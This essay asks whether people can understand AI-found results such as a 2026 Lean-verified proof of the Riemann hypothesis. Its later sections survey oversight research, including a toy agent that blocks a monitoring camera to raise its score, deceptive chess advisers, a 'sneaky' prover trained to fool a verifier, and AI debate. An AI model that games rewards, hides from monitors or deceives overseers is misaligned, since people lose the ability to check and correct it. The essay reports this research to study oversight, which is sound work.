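People often can't read an AI's proof, so they rely on software such as Lean. Lean is a programming language in which people or AI systems write proofs precisely enough for a computer to check every step. Xataka's *Si la pregunta es cómo podemos saber que una solución matemática es correcta sin entenderla* explains that it has two layers. A large program, the *elaborator*, translates the proof and all its shortcuts into a minimal logical language. A small program, the *kernel*, then checks that each step follows from the axioms and from what it has already accepted. For example, if it has accepted A and that A implies B, it will accept B. Mistakes in the elaborator do little harm, because the kernel checks its output. Programmers have also written kernels in several languages, and as Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check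 new results* points out, a bug in one is unlikely to be in another.

The kernel only accepts or rejects a proof. Xataka compares it to an auditor, who can confirm that a company's accounts balance without knowing anything about its business. A proof may have a million valid steps and no indication of which few contain the main idea, and someone who read them all might learn as little as a player who reads an endgame tablebase.

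In August, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University proved, with the help of language models, that the Euler equations, which describe fluids without friction, can "blow up", meaning that some quantity in the flow becomes infinite. Lean confirmed the proof. But the models' explanation in English was barely readable, Scientific American reports, so the two, who still had to learn why the theorem was true, began working through the steps one at a time to write them out for other people.

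A claim that Lean has checked something can also mean less than it seems to. In October OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 45% of them with Lean code. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about Lean, recommends testing such code before relying on it, and notes that nobody had done this systematically for OpenAI's papers. According to a passage from the post that theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes on Mastodon, about 38 of 290 results with code never state the paper's main theorem in Lean. One paper claims to prove a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI hadn't claimed that the code proved the conjecture, but a reader who saw "with Lean code" could easily have assumed that it did.

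Mathematicians needed machines to check proofs before AI wrote any. In 1998, Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof of the Kepler conjecture, which says that no way of stacking spheres is denser than a greengrocer's pile of oranges. Twelve referees spent four years on the proof and were only "99%" sure of it. Hales then led a project to check the whole proof by computer, which took from 2003 to 2014. Hales and Ferguson, though, could explain the proof's strategy from the start.

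### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the *zeta function*, whose zeros control how evenly the prime numbers are spread. The hypothesis is that all of these zeros lie on the line where the real part of the input is ½, except for some that mathematicians understand completely.

On 20 November 2026 Alpöge released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis he had found with Anthropic's model Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean code and a four-page note, with no ordinary paper. Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that he worked with Claude for about six weeks, steering the search while Claude proposed and developed arguments. He doesn't yet understand all of them. In his note, quoted in Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), he wrote that Claude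 "far outpaced me near the finish line".

A day later, although nobody had read the proof, the people who develop Lean and Mathlib, its shared library of mathematics, declared "full confidence" in it. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains why. Alpöge proved the same statement that experts had already vetted for Mathlib, and two separate tools confirmed the match. Dozens of people compiled the code. Several independent checkers accepted the proof, including two that have been formally proved never to accept a false one. The theorem is therefore as certain as any in mathematics.

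The original length was misleading. Techno-Science's *Riemann hypothesis* (2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged the code contained a lot of unnecessary material and later called his figure of more than 250,000 pages a joke. On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, published a version of about 76,000 lines. At 50 lines to a page, that is a drop from 340,000 pages to about 1,500, which is shorter than some proofs people have written.

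How much do they understand? The outline is fairly clear. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), an illustrated guide to the code, divides the argument into one hard estimate and two steps that experts understand well:

1. The hard estimate puts a ceiling on certain sums over the primes. Within suitable ranges of x, which occur arbitrarily far out, the sums stay below x raised to a power only slightly above ½.
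2. A zero to the right of the line would eventually push such a sum through the ceiling. So there are no zeros to the right.
3. The zeta function has a mirror symmetry about the line, so there are none to the left either.

Experts could have supplied most of the last two steps themselves. The ceiling was the missing part for 167 years, and it is also the part they don't understand. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026), a 265-page draft guide to the proof written with the help of three AI systems, derives the Riemann hypothesis from the ceiling and some other estimates. It reduces the ceiling to thirteen further hypotheses but proves none of them outright. *The Riemann Hypothesis for humans* (Holtz, 2026) gives a shorter derivation that also stops before the crucial arithmetic bound.

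People have at least a rough idea of how the arithmetic works. According to *Důkaz Riemannovy hypotézy zkrácen o 99,6 %*, an article on the Czech site Root.cz, the proof connects the primes to elliptic curves, a much-studied family of equations, and builds objects that must be both small and divisible by a very high power. These requirements conflict for the same reason that a whole number divisible by a million can't lie between 1 and 999,999. Root.cz also mentions two complete expositions in ordinary mathematical language, of 1,687 and 1,155 pages. AI wrote much of both, and nobody independent has reviewed either in full.

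People can therefore teach part of the proof of the Riemann hypothesis but can only check the rest, at least for now. It is less clear whether the hard part contains a new concept. In Hindustan Times' *AI has conquered mathematics’ greatest challenge*, the Oxford mathematician Jonathan Keating says that at first glance it uses something "completely different" from an earlier AI proof of a weaker statement, the quasi-Riemann hypothesis.

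Number theorists had analyzed that earlier proof within two weeks of OpenAI's announcement on 6 October. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reports that it took no new concepts, although they had long expected that it would. Alexander Dunn, some of whose techniques the proof uses, calls it "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas". Keating thinks people had toyed with many of the ingredients but perhaps lacked the courage, the foresight or "the mental capacity" to put them together. A lack of courage would put the proof at the *overlooked* level, like a fifth-line shoulder hit in Go, whereas a lack of mental capacity sounds more like longer calculation.

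There may also be a human proof of the full hypothesis. Alessandro Maria Masullo wrote a 900-page draft without AI and had shown it to other mathematicians months before Alpöge's announcement. They are still working through it, so its correctness remains in doubt, unlike that of Claude's proof. If the draft is right, one person was able to prove the theorem without AI, even if one person could not have found Claude's proof.

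### Is a proof without understanding worth having?

On 11 September 2026, twenty-five winners of the Fields Medal, one of the highest honours in mathematics, published the declaration *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, which Tao also posted on his blog. They accept that language models can solve major open problems, but argue that solving problems is only "a tool and proxy" for the real goal of conceptual understanding.

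The medallists argue that a solution to a famous problem used to be a sure sign of new insight. Other mathematicians would spend years discussing and simplifying it, until a student could learn it from a textbook. They say AI companies now rush to announce solutions without isolating the new ideas or properly crediting earlier work, and they fear that a flood of true-or-false answers will damage the process that turns a solution into knowledge. Their complaint is about time and incentives, and would apply equally to proofs that any graduate student could follow. They don't claim that people are incapable of understanding the AI proofs.

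More than 7,000 people signed the declaration within a week, but some mathematicians were unconvinced, and two of them replied in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026). One of them, Timothy Nguyen of Google DeepMind, argues that mathematicians routinely use theorems they haven't fully understood. The proof of the classification of finite simple groups, for example, takes up thousands of pages, more than any one person can fully absorb. He regards understanding as selective and even "a luxury", and thinks a verified machine proof adds to what mathematicians can use. But somebody has understood each part of the classification proof, while there may not yet be anyone who understands the hardest part of the Riemann proof.

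M. Levent Doğan, a postdoctoral researcher in Munich, agrees that understanding is the point but finds the declaration naïve. Universities and journals have rewarded the number of papers for decades, so he thinks it strange to blame machines for becoming efficient at producing them. He also questions the assumption that AI's skill will stop at proving theorems. The Riemann proof is some evidence for his view, since AI systems helped to shorten its code and write every long exposition of it. But an AI's exposition can be as unhelpful as the one Buckmaster and Alpöge received, so someone still has to find out whether people learn from it.

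A month after the declaration, Hales wrote in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (2026) that what matters to him is instead the consistency of mathematics and its reliability "in support of science and civilization". An engineer can rely on a theorem whose proof nobody understands, but such a proof is much less useful to a number theorist who hopes to prove the next theorem. Tao said in a March interview that mathematicians prize the Riemann hypothesis partly because they are fairly sure a proof will need a new kind of mathematics or a new connection between distant fields. The New Indian Express' *An AI-yo moment for mathematics* quotes him on Alpöge and Claude's result: "We’ve learned almost nothing mathematically from what they did." That was fair when the proof was 17 million lines of code, but it is a little less fair now that people have a map of the argument.

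### An experiment that looked impossible

A design has no proof, but a laboratory test can show that it works. Here too, people may know that it works without knowing why. The entanglement experiment that Mario Krenn's program designed, one of the cases that Dharna and colleagues collected, could have remained a working design that people didn't understand.

Krenn and his colleagues found the principle behind a design that a computer program had produced. Certain crystals can turn one particle of light into a pair. If the light leaving two such crystals follows exactly the same paths, nobody can tell which crystal a pair came from, and the pair's quantum state combines both possibilities. Adding more crystals in the same way adds more possibilities. The principle doesn't depend on the layout the program found, so the physicists could reuse it. If they had only tested the design successfully,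 they would have had one working device but no principle to apply elsewhere.

The program's output was easier to understand because it was a list of standard optical components, and Krenn could inspect each one and ask what would happen without it. The Jacobian counterexample fits on three lines, so it is also easier to examine part by part, however surprising it is.

### Has any result resisted explanation?

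None of the famous results of 2026 has clearly resisted sustained effort to understand it. People explained most of the Jacobian counterexample in a day, simplified the Exponential Time refutation within a week and worked out the quasi-Riemann proof in less than two weeks. The referees of the Kepler proof had four years, but the full Riemann proof has been public for only about two weeks, which is too short for sustained effort on a theorem of this size.

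This record is less reassuring than it looks, because experts choose which results to explain. They started with the ones that mattered most to them, and probably with those that looked easiest to understand. Quanta presented the quasi-Riemann proof as unusual among recent AI proofs because people had unpacked it. Most of OpenAI's 722 papers have received far less attention. Tao warns of what The Decoder's *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* calls "proof overload", with results arriving faster than people can review them. Until someone has had time to study a proof, we can't tell whether people are able to understand it.

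A proof's length is also a poor guide to how long it will remain hard to understand. The Riemann code lost more than 99% of its lines in five days. Gamburd's unreadable thirty-line algebra proof has nothing obvious to cut, so it may take longer to understand, though it isn't clear how hard anyone has tried to explain it. Rubinstein's thirteen hypotheses should be a fairer test, because many able number theorists are eager to know why they are true.

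## Is there anything that no human mind could understand?

If people still didn't understand the hardest part of the Riemann proof after two hundred years, they would suspect that it was beyond them, but they couldn't be sure. Some philosophers have tried to settle the question by arguing from the nature of the mind.

### Closed minds

In the *Critique of Pure Reason* (1781), Immanuel Kant proposed the broadest limit, arguing that people know things only as they appear to the human mind, never as they are in themselves. He held that space and time are forms the mind gives to everything it perceives, and that the mind also supplies the basic concepts, such as cause and effect, that it uses to think about what it perceives. On his account, better instruments can't overcome this limit, because every measurement is another appearance.

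If Kant is right that humans can know only appearances, a successful AI doesn't get past that limit either. The networks that recognise a patient's sex from the retina learned from photographs, and AlphaZero learned a game that people invented. On his view, these systems found patterns among appearances, and their accuracy is no evidence that they reached things in themselves.

A limit that some other kind of mind could cross has more to do with AI. Colin McGinn, in *Can We Solve the Mind—Body Problem?* (1989), calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts can't extend to a grasp of it. Monkeys are presumably closed to the property of being an electron, but electrons are no less real for that. McGinn thinks people are in the same position about how the brain produces consciousness. His argument runs roughly as follows:

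1. Some natural property of the brain, P, explains consciousness. The alternative is a miracle.
2. People can look for P by introspection or by studying the brain.
3. Introspection reveals experiences, but not how they depend on the brain. Analysing the concept of pain, for instance, doesn't reveal this either.
4. The senses don't reveal P, because they present things laid out in space, and no spatial property seems able to explain why a brain has experiences.
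5. People can't infer P from what they observe in the brain. Physical observations call only for physical explanations, so nothing would ever force scientists to introduce P.
6. Neither route leads to P, so human minds are closed to it.

McGinn also uses the example of bats, which navigate by echolocation. He argues that a complete theory of consciousness would explain how a bat's brain produces the experience of echolocation, so understanding the theory would require grasping what that experience is like. People can't do this because they have never had the experience. He recognises that this only rules out understanding a general theory, and that people might still be able to explain human consciousness.

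Step 5 looks like the weakest. Researchers can ask people what they feel while recording their brain activity, and look for a theory of why the two go together, so they don't have to work only from physical observations. McGinn considers introspection and the study of the brain separately, and his argument doesn't rule out a new concept invented to connect them.

He expects that descendants with much larger frontal lobes would still be stumped, as long as they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. If he is right, a mind that could solve the problem might have to think about brains in the way that people think about numbers, and a program does not do that merely by calculating further than people do.

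### Problems and mysteries

Chomsky (2014), in *Science, Mind, and Limits of Understanding*, argues from biology that human understanding has limits. The genes that enable people to grow arms and legs also prevent them from growing wings, and he expects the mind's abilities and limits to share a source in the same way. Rats can't learn a maze based on prime numbers, however long they train, because they lack the concept. Chomsky distinguishes *problems*, which a species has the capacity to solve, from *mysteries*, which it doesn't, and considers it a truism that some things are mysteries for humans.

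Pierre Jacob, in *What Kind of Creatures Are We?*, a review of Chomsky's 2016 book of that name, points out that saying there are mysteries humans cannot understand is much easier than specifying one. Jacob also doubts Chomsky's comparison between the human capacities for science and language. Children acquire their first language without explicit teaching, whereas people learn science from teachers and develop it by arguing with one another. Because the capacity for science depends so much on other people, its limits may be less fixed than those of a single brain.

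Fodor (1983) extends the point beyond biology in *The Modularity of Mind*. He calls a mind *epistemically bounded* if its structure significantly restricts which beliefs it can entertain, and he thinks every mind is bounded. If so, there must also be thoughts that AI systems are unequipped to think, and these needn't be the same ones that people are unequipped to think. One could reply that people can acquire a concept by deferring to experts or instruments, as most of us do with "quark", but deference only lets someone talk about quarks, not predict what they will do.

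Gravity is Chomsky's best historical example of a limit on human understanding. Galileo, Descartes and their successors counted a theory as intelligible only if it described a mechanism whose parts push on one another, like those of a clock. Newton's gravity acts across empty space, which Newton considered absurd. Later physicists stopped worrying about this, but in Chomsky's view they never made the world intelligible and settled for theories of it that they could understand.

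Nobody has ever understood gravity by Newton's standard, but physics students do understand it if understanding means being able to predict, explain and handle new cases. Some disputes about whether a machine's discovery is "beyond us" may come from the same difference in standards.

### Minds with tools

*The end of science?* (Boudry, Vlerick and Edis, 2020) distinguishes two failures that McGinn and Chomsky tend to conflate. People might be unable to form an accurate theory of some part of the world, or they might have one but be unable to grasp it intuitively. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017), an earlier paper by Vlerick and Boudry, makes the same point against McGinn. His reports of how baffling consciousness feels are at most evidence of the second failure.

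Their example is the *tesseract*, a cube with four dimensions. Nobody can picture one as easily as an ordinary cube, but its parts are easy to count. Moving a square through a third dimension produces a cube, and moving a cube through a fourth produces a tesseract. The cube's 8 corners become 16, half at the start of the movement and half at the end. Its 12 edges also double, and each of the 8 corners traces out a new one, so a tesseract has

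2 × 12 + 8 = 32 edges

Someone who follows this can do the same for five dimensions, and so understands something they can't picture.

Boudry and colleagues also object to judging human understanding by what a single unaided brain can grasp. Detectors convert ultraviolet light and gravitational waves into forms that people can perceive. Writing and mathematics extend what people can think about, and scientists can divide up a subject too large for any one of them. Visitors from space 40,000 years ago might have concluded that human brains, adapted to slow travel and weak gravity, would never understand curved space-time. Physicists now understand it, though human brains have hardly changed since then.

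Quantum mechanics is a harder case. It predicts extremely well but is remote from anything people can picture. Beginners have to trust the calculations, but after years of practice and many imperfect metaphors, experts can often tell that a result is wrong before they can say why. Boudry and colleagues therefore expect any limit to make progress take more and more effort rather than stop it completely.

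Boudry and colleagues want anyone who says people will never understand something to show that no possible combination of tools, including future ones, would help them understand it. This is a fair demand to make of McGinn, who makes that kind of claim. But failing to meet it would not show that people can understand everything, and Boudry and colleagues accept that some theories may remain beyond full comprehension.

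Their argument also must limit what counts as extending a mind. If every useful machine counted, people would "understand" whatever their AI systems could do, and the question would become trivial. A climate model extends its users' understanding because they know what its equations represent and can ask what happens if one changes. A device that only prints correct answers gives them those answers without extending their understanding. Dividing a subject among experts has a similar drawback, because a community may understand a theory that no single member could explain from beginning to end.

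### From computing to understanding

The physicist David Deutsch goes further than Boudry and colleagues. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), he argues that people are *universal explainers*, able to explain anything that can be explained. An online discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, quotes his reply to the astronomer Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond human brains, just as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's.

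Deutsch argues, in response to Rees, that if human brains lack only speed and memory, computers can supply both, as pencil and paper have done for centuries. If they lack something else, then in his view Rees is saying that the world isn't explicable, which Deutsch compares to believing in the supernatural.

The first option relies on the computer science result that a *universal* computer can run any program, given enough time and memory. A person with enough time and paper can follow the same instructions by hand. So if a superhuman mind works by computation, a person could in principle carry out every step of its thinking.

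A person could carry out every step of an AI's computation by hand without understanding its reasoning. Suppose a chess network needs a billion multiplications to evaluate one position, and a person does one per second without stopping. After about 32 years, they would have a number showing which side is winning, but no idea why. The philosopher John Searle made a similar point with his *Chinese room*, in which a person who knows no Chinese answers questions in Chinese by following a rulebook. Some philosophers reply that the person and the rulebook together understand Chinese, but even if that is true, the person alone still doesn't.

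Understanding can also outrun computing. One participant in the discussion mentions the *Ackermann function*, which three rules define:

- A(0, n) = n + 1
- A(m, 0) = A(m − 1, 1)
- A(m, n) = A(m − 1, A(m, n − 1))

Working through small cases of the Ackermann function A(m, n) gives A(1, n) = n + 2, A(2, n) = 2n + 3 and A(3, n) = 2^(n+3) − 3. Each increase in m repeats the previous operation, so adding turns into multiplying and multiplying into taking powers. A(4, 2) already has 19,729 digits. A student can see why A(5, 5) is so large even though nobody could write it out.

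Another participant defends Deutsch and points out that he doesn't equate computing with explaining. That seems right, but then the universality of computers can't establish that people are universal explainers. Writing on paper adds storage but doesn't increase how much a person can hold in mind at once, and that limit is part of what puts a strategy outside the human window.

Deutsch's second option doesn't account for McGinn's position. McGinn says consciousness has an entirely natural explanation that human minds can't understand, just as monkeys can't understand the explanation of lightning. Deutsch would answer that people, unlike monkeys, are universal explainers, but this is the claim in dispute. His objection works better as advice against deciding too early that something is beyond us, since that explains nothing and anyone who believes it will stop looking for an explanation.

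Chomsky raises a different objection to Deutsch: "infinite is of course not the same as limitless". English contains infinitely many sentences, none of them Greek, and the infinite set of whole numbers leaves out most numbers. The first example is somewhat weak, since an English speaker can learn Greek and translate most of it. The second is better, because there are more real numbers than possible computer programs, so most real numbers have digits that no program can generate. But this limit applies to every computer, however intelligent, so it doesn't put people at a disadvantage.

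### An air conditioner in the tenth century

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about the dangers of superhuman AI, calls an agent *cognitively uncontainable* if people can't anticipate the strategies it might use. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* gives the chess computer Deep Blue as an example. Anyone who could predict all its moves could play at least as well by making the same moves.

An agent can be uncontainable without being more capable overall if it searches options that people don't consider. One example is the program that beats KataGo but otherwise plays Go at a novice level. In a small enough game, being more capable doesn't help, since anyone who knows the basic strategy of noughts and crosses can draw against a perfect player.

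In the more interesting case, *strong uncontainability*, the agent's plan works through facts or laws that the observer doesn't know, so the observer wouldn't expect it to succeed even after seeing the whole plan. Yudkowsky imagines asking someone in the tenth century how to cool a house. They might suggest diverting a stream through the living room, and would understand that plan if someone else suggested it.

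An air conditioner is different. It compresses a gas, which makes the gas hot, and lets the gas give off that heat outdoors. The gas then expands and becomes cold enough to cool the air indoors. A tenth-century builder who didn't know how pressure affects temperature, or that electricity can drive a motor, could have a perfect drawing of every part and still not expect cold air.

The builder lacks knowledge. People in the tenth century had the same kind of brain as people today, and a teacher with a pump could have shown them that compressed air gets hot. They could also have switched on a working machine and felt the result, so Arbital specifies that nobody runs the machine or explains it. Yudkowsky cites the gap between the centuries as evidence that strong uncontainability is common, but the example also shows that strong uncontainability doesn't require a superior kind of mind.

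Someone who didn't know the physical laws behind an air conditioner could study its design without foreseeing that it would cool the air. The antibiotic halicin was a milder case, since chemists knew its structure but didn't foresee that it would kill bacteria. Chess is different because players know all the rules, so a surprising move can't depend on a law they have never heard of.

Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with a different domain, the human mind. His essay *AGI Ruin* argues that human minds are poorly understood and subject to odd effects such as optical illusions and hypnosis. A superhuman AI might therefore persuade someone by a method that they couldn't see through even if they could read its plan. This is a reason to expect surprises, but psychologists might still explain the method afterwards. Roman Yampolskiy treats cognitive uncontainability as another name for the unpredictability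 of AI, and people can understand something later even if they couldn't predict it.

*Strong uncontainability* leaves open whether a superintelligence might have powers that nobody could ever explain to people, even after they had seen them. A chimpanzee that encounters an air conditioner is in this position, because it would learn nothing from a lesson on pressure.

### What a superhuman strategy could show

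People may fail to understand something because they lack a sense organ, enough time and memory, or a concept. *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) lists further possibilities, including limits on how a mind combines its concepts and on which hypotheses it can reach. People in this debate often treat evidence for one kind of limit as evidence for another.

A missing sense is the easiest human limitation to make up for. A machine that succeeds by using signals people can't detect may show that human senses are limited, but an instrument can convert those signals into a picture or a number. McGinn agrees that people can form concepts of things they can't perceive, as they did with atoms.

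AlphaGo Zero's search and the endgame tablebases clearly show that people lack time and memory. This kind of limit may also be permanent. If the shortest usable description of a strategy is too large for a human brain to hold, no amount of teaching can make a person understand it. Such strategies very probably exist, so there is probably something that no single human mind could understand. But a larger memory would overcome this limit, and every finite machine has a similar one.

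A superhuman strategy can also show that people currently lack a concept, and some of AlphaZero's ideas may have shown this about the four grandmasters. The grandmasters improved afterwards, which suggests that they were able to understand whatever they had been missing.

If something is permanently closed to human minds, no teaching, notation, tool or collaboration, present or future, would enable anyone to understand it. A machine's success shows only that its strategy works. It doesn't show that all future attempts to teach the strategy would fail, and teaching even one person to understand it would refute the claim of permanent closure.

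Repeated failure is better evidence, although its strength depends on how good the attempts are. Suppose someone initially thinks closure is as likely as not, and believes that each attempt would have a 20% chance of success if the idea were learnable. After ten independent failures, the probability of closure is

1 / (1 + 0.8¹⁰) ≈ 0.90

If each attempt had only a 2% chance of success, the same ten failures would raise the probability to 0.55. These numbers are invented, and real attempts are rarely independent, because teachers share textbooks and habits. Nobody knows the chance of success with tools that don't exist yet.

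A theory of the human mind might make a stronger case that some things are beyond human understanding than a count of past failures would. Boudry and colleagues think this approach leads to a paradox, because McGinn would have to know a good deal about consciousness to show that people can't understand it. Chomsky sees no contradiction in humans studying the limits of their own understanding, and suggests that experiments could help to locate those limits.

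Researchers understand prime numbers, so they know what the rats are missing and can rule out a badly designed maze as the reason the rats fail. An AI might someday, in the same way, understand something that people are missing. People could then see their best students fail on new cases that the AI solved easily, but they couldn't tell for themselves whether the lessons could have been better.

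## How can people check a strategy they could not have found?

People can test whether an AI's suggestion works without understanding it, as the laboratory tests of halicin showed. A club player can copy a chess program's move and see who wins. When a trial is too slow or too dangerous, people can look at how often the AI has been right before, check its reasoning step by step, or have a second AI look for mistakes.

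### Trying it out

A trial is useful only if the outcome arrives in time to act on it and people can tolerate a failure. It also needs a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. A chess player who doubts a program's move can return to the same position and try another, but a government that follows an AI's advice and avoids a recession can't go back to find out whether the recession would have come anyway.

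The strategy must also be unable to interfere with the measurement. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) describes a toy game in which a program earns a point for each block it pushes into a hole. The designers want it to push in only one, so a camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a block go in. A program that learned to maximise its total score used one block to obstruct the camera's view, then pushed both blocks into the hole, which scored higher than doing what the designers wanted.

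### How long a track record has to be

Suppose an adviser repeatedly recommends one of two options, and people later learn which option was better. A useless adviser is right 50% of the time and a moderately good one 60%. To tell which kind they have, people might accept a 5% risk of seeing a difference from chance where there is none, and want an 80% chance of noticing a real one. The number of decisions they need is

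n = [(1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5)]² ≈ 194

The square roots measure how much luck affects a single decision, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. Over 194 decisions, the useless adviser should be right about 97 times and the better one about 116 times. If people trust an adviser only if it is right at least 111 times, they will trust a useless one about once in 40 tries and the better one about four times in five.

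Smaller differences take many more decisions to detect. An adviser who is right 55% of the time needs 783 decisions to stand out from chance. Comparing two advisers directly, one right 60% of the time and the other 50%, takes about 388 decisions from each.

Chess programs can play 194 games in a day. If a government learned the outcome of five comparable economic decisions a year, it would need almost 39 years to collect as many results, and by then a different system would be giving the advice. The decisions must also be independent. A general may make hundreds of decisions in one war, but they share an enemy and a set of assumptions, so they may provide only as much evidence as a few independent ones. For war, law and economic policy, a long enough record may never exist.

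Ruling out rare disasters takes even more data. To be 95% confident that an adviser causes a disaster in fewer than one decision in 1,000, people need to see about 3,000 decisions without one, because 0.999³⁰⁰⁰ is about 0.05. This works only if future decisions resemble past ones, which they may not. For example, nobody had seen KataGo's weakness with rings in its ordinary results.

When people cannot check a strategy against its outcomes, they have to judge it by what the adviser tells them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) reports that when people were unsure of an answer, language models could persuade them of a false one as easily as a true one. False arguments were less persuasive than true ones only with people who were already confident of the truth and so needed advice least.

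### Two chess games with lying advisers

An adviser who intends to deceive can also build a good record on purpose. In 2023 a LessWrong user called Zane organised two chess games to see how people cope with such advisers. In the first, which Zane recounts in *Deception Chess*, a weak player called Alex played a computer with help from three stronger players. Two of the three secretly wanted Alex to lose, and Alex knew some of the advice would be dishonest.

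Zane estimated Alex's rating at 800 to 900, the computer's at 1,200 to 1,300 and the advisers' at about 1,500 to 1,600. Alex won with the advisers' help, whereas the Elo formula, applied to the middle of each range, predicts that Alex would score about 9 points in 100 games against the computer without help.

Alex still misjudged the advisers, giving a 70% chance that aphyer, one of the liars, was the honest one. Aphyer had planned to give good advice first and betray Alex later, but the computer played so badly that the chance never came. On move 21, aphyer talked Alex out of a queen move by inventing a worry that the queen might get trapped. A chess engine later showed that the queen really could have been trapped, and that Zane, the honest adviser, had been recommending a serious mistake. When Zane later suggested a sacrifice to reach a simpler winning position, the others found it too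 suspicious.

Alex mostly judged the suggested moves rather than the people suggesting them, and found it much easier to compare moves than to think of good ones. Help from an unreliable source can therefore be useful. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar result without deliberate deception. People who could chat with an error-prone language model did substantially better than either the model or people on their own.

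The second game went worse. Max, who was new to chess, had three advisers with Chess.com ratings of around 1,900, and again two were lying. They could rarely discuss more than a move or two ahead with him, so they argued from general principles. This made it hard for the honest adviser to show why his suggestions were better. Short of time, Max followed a liar's advice and captured a rook, though the honest adviser insisted it was a terrible blunder. Max lost his queen as a result, and soon lost the game.

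Max was also confused about chess notation and didn't know there were two liars, so the gap in skill may not have been his main problem. Zane never organised a third game, and two games can't show how large a skill gap people can manage.

### Checking each step

A proof checker such as Lean verifies every step of an argument, but most advice isn't a formal proof, and small doubts about its steps add up. Suppose a plan has 500 steps that all have to be right, and each has an independent 99.9% chance of being right. The chance that the whole plan is right is

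0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 0.61

A strategy is easier to check if its individual steps are easy to check. Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) studied this in *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, using a language model that solved primary-school mathematics problems. When they trained it only to get the right answers, it solved more problems, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became almost unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to judge each solution became slower and less accurate.

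The researchers then trained the model, which they call the *prover*, together with a much smaller *verifier* that learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones. In its helpful role, the prover earned rewards for correct solutions that convinced the verifier. In its sneaky role, it earned them for wrong solutions that did so. After each round, the researchers trained a new verifier on a mixture that included the latest attempts to fool it. They were aiming for two properties:

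- *Completeness*: the helpful prover's solutions are correct, and the verifier accepts them.
- *Soundness*: the verifier rejects every wrong solution, even from a prover that is trying to fool it.

Neural networks can only approximate these. Still, over several rounds the helpful prover solved more problems, and people judged its solutions faster and more accurately. This happened even though the researchers had trained it to convince a small model, not a person. By the end, its solutions were as easy to check as before training and were correct much more often. But it solved fewer problems than the model trained only for correct answers. The researchers call this loss the *legibility tax* and suggest that a model might avoid it by keeping its working separate from the explanation it gives others.

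Training worked when the verifier had between about a sixtieth and a thousandth of the prover's compute. At a ten-thousandth, training became unstable, and a verifier as large as the prover led to solutions that were correct but hard to follow. The method also used problems with known answers, which people wouldn't have for a strategy they can't check any other way. They would have to hope that the prover still writes clearly when it moves beyond problems people can already solve.

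An argument with no wrong steps can still give a false impression of what the adviser can do. *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) examines language models that answer advanced science questions by shortcuts. For example, a model might answer a question meant to test mathematical analysis by repeatedly halving the range that contains the number. Every step is correct, and a program that looked for faulty steps was only about 42% precise at detecting such shortcuts. The shortcut doesn't matter to someone who just needs the number, but someone who takes the answer as evidence that the model can do the analysis may trust it with a harder problem, where halving doesn't work.

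### Having two systems criticise each other

In *debate*, which Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for different answers and a less capable judge decides between them. Each system gains by exposing the other's mistakes, so the judge doesn't have to find them alone.

Suppose two systems disagree about the result of a calculation with a million steps. Each gives its result at the halfway point. If those results differ, the disagreement began in the first half, and otherwise it began in the second. They then divide that half in the same way. After 20 rounds they have narrowed the disagreement to a single step, because 2²⁰ is just over a million, and a judge has to check only that step.

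Many disagreements can't be reduced to a single step that a weaker player could check. This could happen if two programs gave different estimates of the long-term value of AlphaGo's move 37.

Early experiments gave the debaters an advantage by hiding information from the judge. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked questions about science-fiction stories that only the debaters could read. The debaters could quote from the story, and a program confirmed whether each quotation was genuine. For comparison, some judges heard from a single AI adviser, which argued for the wrong answer half the time. The judges chose the right answer this often:

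| Judge | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Person | 60% | 78% | 88% |

AI judges reached more accurate verdicts when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate ones when a single adviser was more persuasive. However, these judges were mainly hampered by not seeing a text, and a genuine quotation could show them part of it. A Go player already sees the whole board, so a debater can't help in the same way.

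In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) used AI judges on nine tasks. The judges did better with debate than with a single adviser on every task. But on tasks where the judge saw everything the debaters saw, debate gave little or no advantage over answering without help.

More recent experiments suggest that debate helps in some such cases. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), one model solved programming or logic problems, a second copy of it criticised the answers, and a weaker model judged them. In three of five pairings of models, judges scored 7 to 16 points higher with a critic than with the solver's arguments alone, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. The other two pairings showed no clear effect.

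Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognising wrong answers and the judge checked the criticism. Where it failed, judges tended to report the critic's disagreement as an opinion instead of checking it. One critique provided most of the benefit, and further rounds made no measurable difference. Five pairings are too few to establish a general rule, but the pattern is plausible because a counterexample only helps a judge who tests it.

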